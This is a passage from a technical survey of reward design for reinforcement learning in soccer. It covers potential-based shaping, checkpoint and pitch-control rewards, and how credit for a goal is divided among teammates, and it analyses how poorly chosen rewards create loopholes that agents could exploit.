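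*Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, leaves out the factor too. It measures progress as a fraction of the starting distance, so completing a stage earns the same amount wherever the robot starts. The robot gets a bonus only once for each completed stage. The new bulb stays in place once installed, so a robot that earned points for this on every step would earn more by waiting for time to run out than by finishing the task. A soccer robot that earns points for standing beside the ball has the same incentive to wait.

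Other changes to the formula can make loops rewarding again. *Designing a skilled soccer team for RoboCup* (2023) gives a ball-pushing skill a reward of 0.15 for every metre the ball moves closer to its target, but limits this reward to between −0.02 and 0.02 per 0.32-second update. If the ball rolls back one metre within one update, the robot loses 0.02 instead of 0.15. If it then pushes the ball forward again over eight updates, 12.5 centimetres at a time, it earns the full 0.15. Ignoring discounting, the round trip gives a net reward of 0.13.

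The reward formula makes this loop possible, but it has not been observed. The designers wanted possession and progress to take priority over speed, and the limit removes the incentive to push the ball faster. A larger part of the reward depends on whether a teammate or an opponent is closer to the ball, which makes it risky to let the ball roll away. *Fiatlux* instead keeps the potential itself between 0 and 1. This is safe because the changes in potential still cancel around a loop, whereas limiting each change separately breaks the cancellation.

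On a physical robot, the distance to the ball is an estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) describes a robot that learns to dribble using its own sensors. It earns rewards for getting closer to the ball and for moving the ball closer to the goal, but only while it tracks the ball without interruption. Otherwise, a sudden correction to the estimated position could look like progress. However, this rule could let a robot earn rewards for approaching the ball while it is in view and lose nothing for drifting away while it is out of view. A separate penalty for losing sight of the ball, which grows for half a second and then levels off, discourages this.

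The same reward has a second exception. When the robot sends the ball toward the goal, it loses no points for being farther from the ball, but it can then earn points by catching up. In principle, a robot could push the ball forward, chase it, knock it back and start again, collecting an unearned reward for approaching the ball each round. A penalty for every step and a bonus of 10 for a goal both make finishing more attractive. Hausknecht and Stone's factor of 3 deals with the same problem while still letting gains and losses for distance to the ball cancel out.

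Sometimes the designer wants repetition. Xu and colleagues used resets in simulation to make the Booster T1 practise its approach and kick repeatedly. They rewarded the ball's velocity toward the goal, but capped this reward at 6.0 so that the robot would not exploit it with excessive ball speeds.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

The cancellation depends on how the episode ends. If the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero and the striker is 20 metres from the ball when it crosses the line, the leftover potential is −1, which cancels the reward for the goal. From farther away, scoring earns less than staying at the ball forever. In theory, a finished episode can move into a state where nothing else happens, and later shaping rewards gradually cancel the leftover amount. A real training program stops before giving those rewards, so the designer has to set the potential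 to zero at every ending, including when the ball goes out or time runs out.

A poorly chosen potential can also mislead a learner early in training. Suppose the striker is between the ball and the opponents' goal. It should run around the ball before kicking it, but a potential based on distance to the ball rewards it just as much for running straight into the ball and knocking it toward its own goal. Going around is still the best policy, but a learner that explores too little may never find it.

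The size of the potential matters for similar reasons. If the striker's potential were −50 per metre instead of −0.05, the theorem would still apply, but the critic would have to estimate returns in the hundreds. A 1% error in an estimate of 500 is 5, which is more than the reward for a goal.

Nor can shaping repair a poor choice of R. If the designer includes the touch bonus in R, vibrating remains the best policy.

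The theorem also doesn't cover how fast an agent learns. Some learning algorithms keep a table of estimated returns for each state and action, and these estimates need starting values. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the potential to a learner's starting values leads to the same updates as giving it the shaping rewards. For these algorithms, a potential is therefore equivalent to an initial guess about how good each state is, which speeds up learning if the guess is good and slows it down if the guess is bad.

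The best potential for each state is the highest return available from it. With this potential, every state has a value of zero under the shaped reward, and the agent can choose well by looking one step ahead. A designer who already knew these values would have little need for training, so in practice the potential has to be a rough estimate.

Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues made such estimates for an agent crossing a grid. The agent lost 1 point per step, and its moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated how many points it would still lose by dividing the number of squares to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of this figure as the potential. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, so they estimated the total number of steps and reduced it in proportion to the number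 of flags collected. A soccer designer could similarly divide an attack into reaching the ball, getting past a defender and shooting. The state would have to record which stages the player had completed.

### A test on a running humanoid

In earlier studies of simple problems, such as grid worlds and balancing a pole on a cart, potential-based shaping made learning much faster. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this also held for a complex robot. A simulated MIT Humanoid learned to run at commanded speeds by controlling ten leg joints while its arms stayed fixed.

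All the robots received a basic reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, with penalties for jerky movement, high joint forces and falling. One group received nothing else. A second group also received direct shaping rewards on every step for staying upright, keeping the body near a height of 0.6 metres and holding the legs straight and symmetrical. A third group instead received rewards for changes in how well it met these three goals. Jeon and colleagues first tuned the weights of all the rewards, then trained each version ten times and compared the versions on the basic reward alone.

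All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training, or about half an hour. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher return, a gain Jeon and colleagues call marginal. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the basic reward.

Direct shaping had a stronger effect on how the robot ran. The robot's average height was 0.596 metres with direct shaping, almost exactly the designers' target, and 0.639 metres with potential-based shaping. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because direct shaping keeps rewarding the robot for staying at the target height, while potential-based shaping rewards only changes, so the robot can run at whatever height suits the basic task.

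Potential-based and direct shaping differed most when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Potential-based shaping worked across a much wider range of weights. With large direct rewards, the robot maximised the shaping terms instead of running well. The direct reward for staying upright did the most damage, because a running body naturally leans and sways. For a designer who has to balance many reward terms, potential-based shaping's tolerance of different weights could save more time than slightly faster learning.

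The robots trained on the basic reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward, and they often fell when turning at speed. Jeon and colleagues think the robots learned this gait early in training because it helped them avoid falling sideways. Both kinds of shaping corrected it. Potential-based shaping is not supposed to change which policy is best, so training on the basic reward had probably stalled on a poor gait, and shaping helped the robots find a better one.

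The theorem did not strictly apply to this experiment. Jeon and colleagues found that the factor γ in the shaping formula made learning unstable, so they set it to 1 in that formula and kept a discount factor of 0.99 elsewhere. By the identity above, this adds a direct reward equal to 1% of the potential on every step. For staying upright, this reward has one five-hundredth of the weight used in direct shaping, so it is unlikely to explain the results.

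The experiment covered a single simulated robot with no ball. The robot also received the basic reward on every step, so the reward was never sparse. Shaping could speed up learning much more for an agent that has not yet scored a goal than it did for these runners.

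## Rewarding territory, possession and passing in simulated soccer

A team that has just started training in Google Research Football may play a full match of 3,000 steps without scoring, so shaping could help it a lot. Kurach and colleagues built two rewards into the simulator. The goal-only reward gives +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding. The *checkpoint reward* adds at most 1 more point for moving the ball closer to the opponents' goal.

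### Ten zones, each worth a tenth of a goal

The checkpoint reward divides the opponents' half into ten zones by distance from their goal. A team earns 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each zone. Each zone pays only once per episode, so crossing the same boundary repeatedly earns nothing. When the team scores, it also collects 0.1 for every zone it has not yet reached, so a player who scores from long range loses nothing by skipping the nearer zones. Ignoring discounting, the return for a match is

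return = goals scored − goals conceded + 0.1 × zones paid

The last term can never exceed 1, however long the match lasts.

Because each zone is rewarded only once, predicting future reward requires knowing which zones have already been rewarded. A player who carries the ball to the edge of the penalty area earns several tenths of a point on the team's first attack and nothing on its fifth, even if every player is standing in the same place. If the agent cannot observe which zones have been rewarded, its critic is trained on different returns for identical inputs and learns something like their average. That estimate is too low early in the match and too high later. Ten extra yes-or-no inputs, one per zone, would solve this. The inputs in Kurach and colleagues' main experiments include the positions of both teams, the ball and the active player, but not which zones have been rewarded.

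The bonus can also change when a player should shoot. Suppose a player has five zone bonuses left to collect, and the episode ends when the attack ends. Shooting now scores 20% of the time. If the player dribbles instead, a defender takes the ball immediately half the time. Otherwise, the player gets through all five zones and can then shoot with a 30% chance of scoring.

| | Shoot now | Dribble, then shoot | Dribble, never shoot |
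| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of scoring | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| Average goal-only reward | **0.20** | 0.15 | 0 |
| Average checkpoint reward | 0.30 | **0.40** | 0.25 |

In this example, the bonus makes dribbling the better choice, although dribbling leads to fewer goals. If the long shot went in less than about 17% of the time, even dribbling without ever shooting would earn more than the long shot. Once the player reaches the last zone, shooting loses no reward and may bring a goal, so the best policy still ends with a shot. But an agent that has not yet learned to shoot can collect most of the bonus by running forward, and its learning may stall there.

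This distortion fades in a full match, because a good team soon collects the rewards for all ten zones and can then gain more only by scoring. It matters more in short drills, where every attack is a new episode and the zone rewards are available again.

### What the checkpoint reward achieved

In 2019, Kurach and colleagues trained three standard algorithms with each reward and tested them against the simulator's built-in team at three levels of difficulty. They judged the results by average goal difference, which leaves out the bonus, so collecting zones alone could not improve a team's result.

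| Algorithm and training steps | Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, 50 million | Goal-only | 0.09 | −0.84 | −1.39 |
| | Checkpoint | 8.71 | 1.11 | −0.75 |
| IMPALA, 20 million | Goal-only | −0.01 | −0.89 | −1.38 |
| | Checkpoint | −1.00 | −1.86 | −2.24 |
| IMPALA, 500 million | Goal-only | 5.14 | −0.36 | −0.47 |
| | Checkpoint | 12.83 | 5.54 | 3.15 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million | Goal-only | 8.16 | 2.01 | 0.27 |
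| | Checkpoint | 7.06 | 2.18 | 1.20 |

PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly, and with enough training both did much better with the checkpoint reward. Ape-X DQN estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It did about equally well with either reward, though the checkpoint reward may have helped against the hard opponent.

After 20 million steps, IMPALA did worse with the checkpoint reward against all three opponents, which is surprising for a reward that is supposed to speed up learning. The tuning may explain this. Kurach and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each algorithm and reward, and for IMPALA they kept the one that performed best after 500 million steps. The combination kept for the checkpoint reward gave about 170 times as much weight to variety in the agent's actions as the one kept without it, which could have slowed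 early progress. Tuning separately gave each reward a fair chance, but the table therefore compares rewards together with their settings.

The choice of reward mattered much less in short drills. Both PPO and IMPALA learned to score on an empty goal within a million steps with either reward. In most of the harder drills they needed 5 to 50 million steps, again with only minor differences between the rewards. These drills often start near the goal, where lucky goals are more common.

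Researchers still use both rewards. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the goal-only reward because it is harder to learn from. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) use the checkpoint reward to train an attacker that faces a goalkeeper and five defenders. Their method, which learns to predict what opponents will do, earned more reward per episode than the alternatives over 20 training runs, but that reward includes the checkpoint bonus. An average of 1.0 could come from an attacker that reaches every zone and never scores, or from one that scores in half of its episodes and reaches no zone in the rest. The comparison is fair because every method received the same reward, but it does not show how many more goals the better method scored.

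### When losing ground ends the episode

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues end an episode as soon as the attacker loses the ball. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) uses a checkpoint-like bonus and ends the episode when the ball returns to the team's own half. This saves simulation time that would otherwise be spent on failed attacks.

The rule also makes a backward pass across the halfway line as bad as losing the ball. If three defenders are closing in on a player just inside the opponents' half, a pass back to a free teammate might succeed 95% of the time and a dribble forward 30% of the time. The pass is usually right in a match because the team can start another attack, but in training it ends the episode with nothing more to earn, so the player should dribble. A team trained this way may score often in the drill but give the ball away constantly in a full match. Tests in full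 matches would reveal this problem, but a higher drill score would not.

### Rewarding the ball's position

Hausknecht and Stone's half-field offense reward, which pays for approaching the ball, moving it toward the goal and scoring, needs no zones. Let d be the player's distance to the ball and D the ball's distance to the goal. Over an attack of T steps, without discounting, the rewards add up to

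(d₀ − d_T) + 3(D₀ − D_T) + 1 for reaching the ball + 5 for a goal

Gains and losses cancel, as they do with a potential, so the agent doesn't need to remember where the ball has been. Unlike the checkpoint reward, this formula immediately subtracts three points for every unit of distance the ball moves away from the goal, even when a backward pass would lead to a better attack. The critic can learn that such a pass leads to more reward later, but only after the agent has tried it often enough.

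*Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) uses a similar reward for players in teams. Each player earns a large reward for first getting within kicking range of the ball, then smaller rewards for moving the ball toward the opponents' goal. A player loses points if the ball gets closer to its team's goal or if the player moves far from the ball. The penalty for leaving the ball suits a lone striker, but in a team it also discourages players from running into space to receive a pass.

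A designer could instead use data from professional soccer to decide which positions are valuable. Van Dommele's bachelor's thesis, *Enhancing Football Simulation Performance in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mapped where 474 assists in the English and French leagues started and ended. The agent earns a reward of up to 0.001 per step for having the ball where assists often start, and up to 0.1 when a different player gets the ball where assists often end.

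This map shows where assists happen, not where passes are most likely to produce goals. If 1,000 passes from one area lead to 10 assists and 100 passes from another lead to 8, the first area ranks higher on the map, although a pass from the second is eight times as likely to lead to a goal. To measure that likelihood, a designer would also need data on the passes that did not lead to goals.

The thesis reports a better goal difference with the new reward than with the goal-only reward in three drills, including 0.53 compared with 0.09 in a three-against-one attack. In the full game against the medium opponent, the new reward did worse than both standard rewards (−1.29, compared with −0.71 for goal-only and −0.29 for checkpoint). This full-game comparison is largely inconclusive because the new agent trained for 5 million steps and the others for 20 million. The figures for the standard rewards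 also differ from those in Kurach and colleagues' tables, where PPO with the checkpoint reward reached +0.38.

### Pitch control as a reward for defending

Gu, De Silva and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Contextual Information through Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Learning*, estimate how dangerous the whole situation is, including players far from the ball. They combine two models from soccer analytics. A *pitch-control* model uses the positions and speeds of the players and the ball to estimate how likely the attackers are to control the ball at each location. A second model estimates how valuable possession is there. The threat at time t is

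threat(t) = Σ [chance that attackers control location i at time t] × [value of possession at i]

Say the attackers have a 50% chance of controlling the ball at the penalty spot, where possession is worth 0.2, and a 90% chance near the halfway line, where it is worth 0.01. A defender who cuts the chance at the penalty spot to 20% reduces the threat by 0.06. Cutting the chance near the halfway line to zero would reduce it by only 0.009. This difference gives defenders a reason to protect the area in front of goal, even when the ball is elsewhere.

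Gu and colleagues trained four defenders against six attackers from the built-in team. They made the goalkeeper stand still because its saves would have hidden the defenders' mistakes. They ran five training runs with the shaping reward and five without it, each for 2 million steps. Against the hardest attackers, the average goal difference was −0.15 with shaping and −0.40 without. At medium difficulty it was −0.12 with shaping and −0.23 without, and at the easy level it was −0.07 with and −0.12 without. Since an episode ended when the attackers scored, defenders trained with shaping conceded in roughly 15% of episodes on the hardest setting, and those trained without it in roughly 40%.

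Gu and colleagues also describe one episode from each team. Without shaping, all four defenders rushed toward the ball and left open space behind them. With shaping, one defender challenged for the ball while another covered the space. This fits the reward well, but two episodes cannot show how often either team defended like this.

The reward depends on the level of threat at each step, not on changes in it, so it lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. If it acts as a penalty, defenders can stop the penalties by committing a foul or putting the ball out of play, which ends the episode with no free kick. The goal-only reward also favours ending the episode, since an attack that has ended cannot produce a goal. Gu and colleagues could remove part of the incentive by rewarding drops in threat instead, and the rest by letting play continue after a foul.

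### Endless passing and holding the ball

Rewards for passing and possession carry a more obvious risk of repetition. A team can exploit some of them without ever attacking, as a calculation from their published values shows:

| Reward | Behaviour | What it earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 for a completed pass, −1 for a failed one (Song and colleagues) | Passing back and forth with 90% success | 0.8 per pass, before weighting |
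| +1 for gaining the ball, −1 for losing it (Song and colleagues) | Losing the ball and winning it back | 0 |
| +1 for a pass that leads directly to a goal (Song and colleagues) | Passing without scoring | 0 |
| Up to 0.1 for a pass into a common assist area (van Dommele) | Passing back and forth within that area | Up to 0.1 per pass |
| Up to 0.001 per step for having the ball where assists start (van Dommele) | Standing there for 3,000 steps | Up to 3 |

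Song and colleagues list the first three rewards as ways to encourage different styles of play. They train a varied set of policies with such rewards, then switch to the goal-only reward so that shaping does not restrict what the team learns. Rewarding assists is the safest way to encourage passing, but agents receive no reward for them until they can already score.

Combining two rewards can create a loop that neither creates alone. *Diversity is Strength* (2023) gives a team 0.2 for gaining possession and takes away 0.2 for losing it, so losing the ball and winning it back nets zero. Some agents can also earn 0.1 for a successful sliding tackle. An agent with both rewards could let an opponent take the ball, win it back with a tackle and gain 0.1 each time. Ten rounds would earn as much reward as a goal, although giving the ball away also risks conceding one.

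In the same work, some agents receive 0.0003 per step for holding the ball, to encourage a more cautious style. Over 3,000 steps this adds up to 0.9, which is less than the 1 point for a goal or the 2 points for winning. A team should therefore still try to win, but a team already ahead has good reason to keep the ball, as human teams often do.

*Designing a skilled soccer team for RoboCup* favours possession more strongly. In its reward for pushing the ball, a team earns the maximum of 0.30 per update if its closest player is at least 0.75 metres closer to the ball than any opponent. Progress toward the target adds at most 0.02. A robot that shields the ball without moving it can therefore earn almost as much as one that advances, although opponents make it hard to keep shielding the ball.

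All these loops are deduced from the formulas. Endless passing appears in published results less often than the formulas would lead one to expect, perhaps because opponents intercept passes, the weights are small or the designers correct the reward before they publish.

*Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) reports a related problem with a goalkeeper agent. With unlimited stamina, the agent can keep moving to save more shots, which a human goalkeeper could not do. The developers consulted a professional goalkeeper and added a reward for staying near the middle line and penalties for jerky movement. Their reward for saves worked correctly, but it did not measure whether the goalkeeper looked human, which they also wanted.

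A designer may also want a team to hold the ball. *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (2025) describes rewards with separate weights, from 0 to 1, for scoring, holding the ball, passing and keeping a chosen distance between players. If the weight for possession is high, a team that keeps the ball and rarely shoots may be following its instructions.

### Lucy-SKG and the problem of adding rewards

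Adding rewards together lets an agent make up for failing at one thing by doing more of another. A player might earn points for being near the ball even if it is on the wrong side to shoot. Moschopoulos, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2023), in *Lucy-SKG*, tried multiplying rewards instead. Their agent plays Rocket League, a video game in which players drive cars and knock a large ball into a goal. They combine n rewards as

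combined reward = ± (|R₁| × |R₂| × … × |Rₙ|)^(1/n)

The combined reward is positive only if every individual reward is positive. If a car scores 0.9 for being close to the ball and 0.1 for being lined up with the goal, the average is 0.5 but the combined reward is 0.3. If its alignment score is −0.5, being closer to the ball lowers the combined reward, from −0.22 at a closeness of 0.1 to −0.67 at 0.9. This makes sense if the car is likely to knock the ball toward its own goal.

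Moschopoulos and colleagues found weaknesses in existing rewards by mapping how much each one gave at each position. One reward for lining up with the goal did not depend on how far the car was from the ball. Another rewarded speed toward the ball, even if the car then hit the ball toward its own goal. They combined alignment with closeness in one reward, and alignment, closeness and speed toward the ball in another. They added these to other rewards rather than multiplying them all together, because multiplying too many rewards weakens the effect of each.

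The combined rewards are part of a potential, but Moschopoulos and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping formula, as Jeon and colleagues did for the running humanoid. Leaving it out adds a small reward for staying in a good position. If the agent stayed there forever, the discounted total of this reward would equal the position's potential. The weights in Lucy-SKG's potential add up to 4.9, so even in a perfect position that total would be less than half the 10 points for an immediate goal.

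Lucy-SKG also receives 0.05 for every touch, the kind of bonus that made the soccer robot vibrate, but here the bonus is small. If the agent touches the ball once per second and rewards lose half their value for every ten seconds of delay, touching the ball forever is worth about 0.75. A goal is worth more than that unless it is over 37 seconds away.

The average episode length still rose during training before it fell. An episode ends after 45 seconds without a touch, and Moschopoulos and colleagues explain that the agent first learned to touch the ball, which kept the episode going and earned more reward. Later it learned that scoring sooner earned even more. They measured the change in episode length, but the explanation is their interpretation. It suggests that an agent early in training can spend some time prolonging play even when scoring earns a higher reward.

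To test the reward itself, Moschopoulos and colleagues put it into Necto, the program that won the 2022 Rocket League bot championship. They trained this version and the original for a billion steps each, then played them against each other in two-against-two matches that ended at the first goal. The version with the new reward won 300–220, or 58% of the matches. In Lucy-SKG's design, without its extra prediction tasks, the version trained with the new reward beat the one trained with Necto's reward 300–158.

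The gain seems real, but multiplication may not have caused it. The new reward also changed how points depended on distance, and it gave them for hitting the ball toward the opponents' goal rather than for hitting it hard in any direction. Training Lucy-SKG to also predict its own rewards and reconstruct its observations helped more. The full version beat the one without these tasks 300–73.

### Searching for a reward automatically

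Moschopoulos and colleagues set their weights by experiment and by studying the maps. A computer can do some of this work with two nested loops. The inner loop trains an agent on a candidate reward, and the outer loop uses the trained agent's score to propose better candidates. Meriçli and colleagues, for example, used a genetic algorithm to search for a reward built from soccer metrics.

The outer score has the same role as the task reward R, and a poor choice causes the same problems. If the outer score is goal difference in full matches, the search will keep a passing bonus only if it helps the team score or defend. If the score is time spent in the opponents' half, the search will favour rewards that produce territory without goals. The shaped return would be the worst choice, because the search could raise it by increasing the bonuses.

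Measuring goal difference this way takes a lot of computing time because every candidate needs its own training run. A search with 50 candidates and 20 generations needs 1,000 runs. Van Dommele's training took about four hours per million steps, so 1,000 runs of 5 million steps each would take about 20,000 hours, or more than two years on one such machine. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total computing time.

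Shorter runs use less compute but can lead to the wrong choice of reward. A search that tested IMPALA after 20 million steps would have rejected the checkpoint reward, even though it was far ahead after 500 million.

A language model can propose a change to the reward without training an agent on every alternative. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a model that can interpret images to choose which skill to encourage next in Google Research Football. In one example, the model's output cited recent high scores from a reward for attacking and recommended working on the team's formation next. The model was instructed to help the team master human-like skills, with a focus on coordination and strategy. This aim differs from winning, since a team could improve at one without improving at the other.

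Because the shaping reward comes from a potential, a poor recommendation should mainly slow learning rather than change which policy is best. If the potential switches from Φ₁ to Φ₂ between episodes, the shaping terms still cancel as usual within each episode. If it switches during an episode, at state s, the difference Φ₁(s) − Φ₂(s) is left over, and an agent could gain extra reward by being in a state where this difference is large when the switch happens. The designer can prevent this by subtracting the difference from the reward at the switch.

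## Dividing reward among teammates

A designer who rewards passing, territory or defending must also decide which players receive the reward. The designer can reward the whole team for a goal or only the players who seem to have produced it. Working out how much each player contributed to a shared result is called the *credit assignment problem*.

A player learns little about its own contribution from a shared reward. Suppose a striker's run into space raises the team's chance of scoring on an attack from 10% to 12%. If the players' only reward is one point each when the team scores, the striker needs about 2,000 attacks with the run and 2,000 without it before the difference in scoring rate reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from luck.

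An individual reward takes fewer attacks to learn from, but it changes what the player learns. If the same run raises the striker's chance of receiving the ball from 20% to 60%, a reward for receiving it reaches the same threshold after about ten attacks of each kind. But that reward teaches the striker to receive the ball, and teammates with the same reward will compete for it.

### Balch's teams of four

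Balch's *Integrating Learning with Motor Schema-Based Control for a Robot Soccer Team* compared the two kinds of reward in a simulator in the late 1990s, using teams of four robots. Each robot observed only whether it was behind the ball (on its own goal's side of it) and chose among three hand-written skills: moving to the ball, getting behind the ball and moving to the back third of the field. With two situations and three skills, each robot had nine possible policies.

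The opponent was a fixed team with the same skills. All its robots got behind the ball when they were in front of it. Once behind it, three "forwards" moved to the ball and a "goalie" stayed back.

Under the team reward, every learning robot received +1 when its team scored and −1 when it conceded. Under the individual reward, only the learning robot closest to the ball when the goal was scored received the +1 or −1. Balch trained ten teams with each reward for 100 games, and each game had ten goals in total.

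| | Team reward | Individual reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score, including early training | 6–4 | 4–6 |
| Policies after training | One forward, with a mix of goalies and midfielders | Four identical forwards |
| Policy changes per game after 100 games | 0.25 | 0.05 |

All ten teams with the individual reward ended up with four forwards, which crowded together as they moved toward the ball. These teams differed from the opponent only in having a fourth forward instead of a goalie. All ten teams with the team reward divided the work among a forward, one or two goalies, and one or two midfielders that always tried to get behind the ball.

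Balch's explanation is that a defender under the individual reward is often punished and never rewarded. The arithmetic supports this. Each goal rewards or punishes only the robot closest to the ball, so the four individual rewards always add up to the goal difference. That total is correct for the team, but the way it is divided discourages defending. Suppose a mixed team wins 6–4, its forward is closest for all six goals scored, and its goalie is closest for all four conceded. The forward earns 6 and the goalie −4. In a crowd of forwards that loses 4–6, the average robot earns −0.5, so a robot does better in the crowd than in goal.

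Teams did learn faster with the individual reward. Their policies had nearly stopped changing after 100 games, while some teams with the shared reward still had a robot switching between goalie and midfielder. But a team can settle quickly on a bad arrangement, so a designer should not treat stable policies as a sign of good play.

These experiments were small, with perfect sensors and one opponent that never adapted. The skills also made useful roles easier to discover, because one skill already sent a robot back to defend. Balch had hoped to use the learning system at RoboCup-97 but ran out of time and entered a version that didn't learn.

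### A touch bonus for two players

A designer can create the same crowding by adding an individual bonus to a shared reward. Suppose two teammates each choose between chasing the ball and finding space. The team scores with probability 0.3 if one chases and the other finds space, 0.1 if both chase, and 0 if neither does. Each player receives a reward of 1 for a goal. The player who reaches the ball first also receives a touch bonus b. If both chase, each is equally likely to get there first.

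One player's average reward is then:

| | Teammate chases | Teammate finds space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player chases | 0.1 + b/2 | 0.3 + b |
| Player finds space | 0.3 | 0 |

If the teammate finds space, chasing is always better. If the teammate chases, chasing is better when 0.1 + b/2 > 0.3, that is, when b > 0.4. Above that value, each player should chase no matter what the other does, and the team's chance of scoring falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

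At b = 0.5, two players who both chase the ball earn 0.35 each. If they took turns chasing and finding space, they would average 0.55 each. But a player that stops chasing while the other continues drops to 0.30, so the team is stuck in a poor equilibrium.

A smaller bonus can still reduce the team's chance of scoring if the players cannot tell which of them should chase. Without a bonus, two players that choose independently and at random do best by each chasing 60% of the time, which gives the team an 18% chance of scoring. With b = 0.2, the rate at which neither player gains by chasing more or less often rises from 60% to 83%, and the chance of scoring falls to about 15%. Letting each player observe who is closer to the ball would remove the need to guess.

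The designer could also give the bonus to both players whenever either touches the ball. Chasing then no longer takes the bonus from a teammate, and in this game the best arrangement is still for one player to chase and the other to stay in space, for any value of b. In a longer game, though, sharing the bonus would not stop the team from touching the ball repeatedly.

### Possession as a shared reward

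Keepers in keepaway share a reward for time in possession. In *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway* (Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann, 2005), a keeper still earns reward for its team's possession after it passes, so each keeper tries to make the rest of the episode as long as possible.

Rewarding a keeper only for its own possession would sometimes teach it to hold the ball when a pass would keep the ball with the team longer. Suppose a keeper can hold the ball for five seconds before losing it, or pass after two seconds to teammates who then keep it for nine. Under the shared reward, passing is worth 11 seconds and holding is worth 5. If only the keeper's own time counts and it doesn't get the ball back, passing is worth 2 and holding is still worth 5.

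The 2005 experiments tested whether keepers could learn from this reward with the 2D simulator's normal vision, which is noisy and limited. In the usual set-up, three keepers played against two takers on a 20-metre square. After about 25 hours of simulated play, the keepers kept possession for an average of 9.6 to 11.1 seconds, depending on the training run. Keepers that always held the ball instead of passing lasted 4.9 seconds, and keepers that chose at random lasted 6.1. In the earlier tests with perfect vision, trained keepers lasted about 15 seconds.

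A simple hand-written policy was a stronger rival. It passed to the most open teammate if that teammate was open enough, and otherwise held the ball. It lasted 8.2 seconds at first and 9.6 after its designer had tried about 30 combinations of settings. Stone and colleagues then compared it with learned policies on squares of different sizes:

| Width of square | Hand-written policy | Learned policies, average |
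| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 m | 19.8 s | 18.2 s |
| 25 m | 15.4 s | 14.8 s |
| 20 m | 9.6 s | 10.4 s |
| 15 m | 6.1 s | 7.4 s |
| 10 m | 2.7 s | 3.7 s |

Learning helped most on small pitches, where the hand-written keepers tended to pass too often. The learned keepers waited until the takers were about to close in from both sides, then passed toward two teammates standing close together on the far side. If the first teammate missed the ball, the second had a good chance of reaching it before a taker did. Clustered players are therefore not always a sign of a bad reward.

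Stone and colleagues also measured how much harder it is to learn alongside other learners. They trained three keepers, then made one start again with two trained teammates whose policies stayed fixed. It learned much faster than three beginners learning together. When two keepers started again beside one trained teammate, they took about as long as three beginners. Final performance was roughly equal in all three cases.

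Larger teams also took longer to learn. Learning levelled off after about 15 hours with three keepers against two takers, 30 hours with four against three, and 70 hours with five against four.

Keepaway avoids much of the problem of assigning credit among teammates because only the keeper with the ball has a real choice to make. A shared reward could work much less well if all the players had to simultaneously learn where to run.

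### When to pay, and whom

Arai and Tanaka (2006), in *Experimental Analysis of Reward Design for Continuing Task in Multiagent Domains*, argue that keepaway has no final goal to show when to give a reward and no obvious way to divide the reward fairly. They found that the choice of reward strongly affected how the keepers played, and that their own reward function led to better keepaway than the conventional reward for every second of possession.

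Arai's *Effects of Shaping a Reward on Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* compares keepaway with balancing a pole, where a designer can penalise the agent when the pole falls. The keepaway equivalent is a penalty for losing the ball. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a penalty of 1 is worth −0.37 if the loss comes after 10 seconds and −0.22 if it comes after 15, so keepers benefit from keeping the ball longer. Without discounting, every episode that ends in a loss has a return of −1, and the reward no longer distinguishes good keepers from bad ones.

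The designer also has to decide which keepers to penalise when the team loses the ball. Suppose the penalty goes only to the last keeper to touch it. A keeper under pressure has a 30% chance of losing the ball if it holds on, but it could instead pass to a closely marked teammate. The pass succeeds 90% of the time, but the teammate then loses the ball 60% of the time. Considering only these two moments, passing reduces the first keeper's expected penalty from 0.3 to 0.1, although it raises the team's chance of losing the ball from 30% to 64%. A shared penalty removes the incentive to make such passes, but it also penalises a third keeper who had nothing to do with the loss.

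According to Arai, individual reward should encourage cooperation more than a common reward does if the designer judges each player's contribution well, but it may leave the team worse off if the designer judges badly. Balch's robots are an example of the second outcome, because being closest to the ball when a goal goes in is a poor measure of who caused it.

### What potential-based shaping changes in a team

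Potential-based shaping leaves a single learner's best policies unchanged. With several learners, each player's best policy depends on what the others do, so the corresponding guarantee is about Nash equilibria. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) showed in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping does not change a game's Nash equilibria. The shaping can still change which equilibrium the players reach.

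The first part follows from looking at one player at a time. Keep the other players' policies fixed and treat those players as part of the environment. If πᵢ is player i's policy, π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's, and Φᵢ is the player's potential, then shaping changes its average return from a starting state s₀ to

J′ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φᵢ(s₀)

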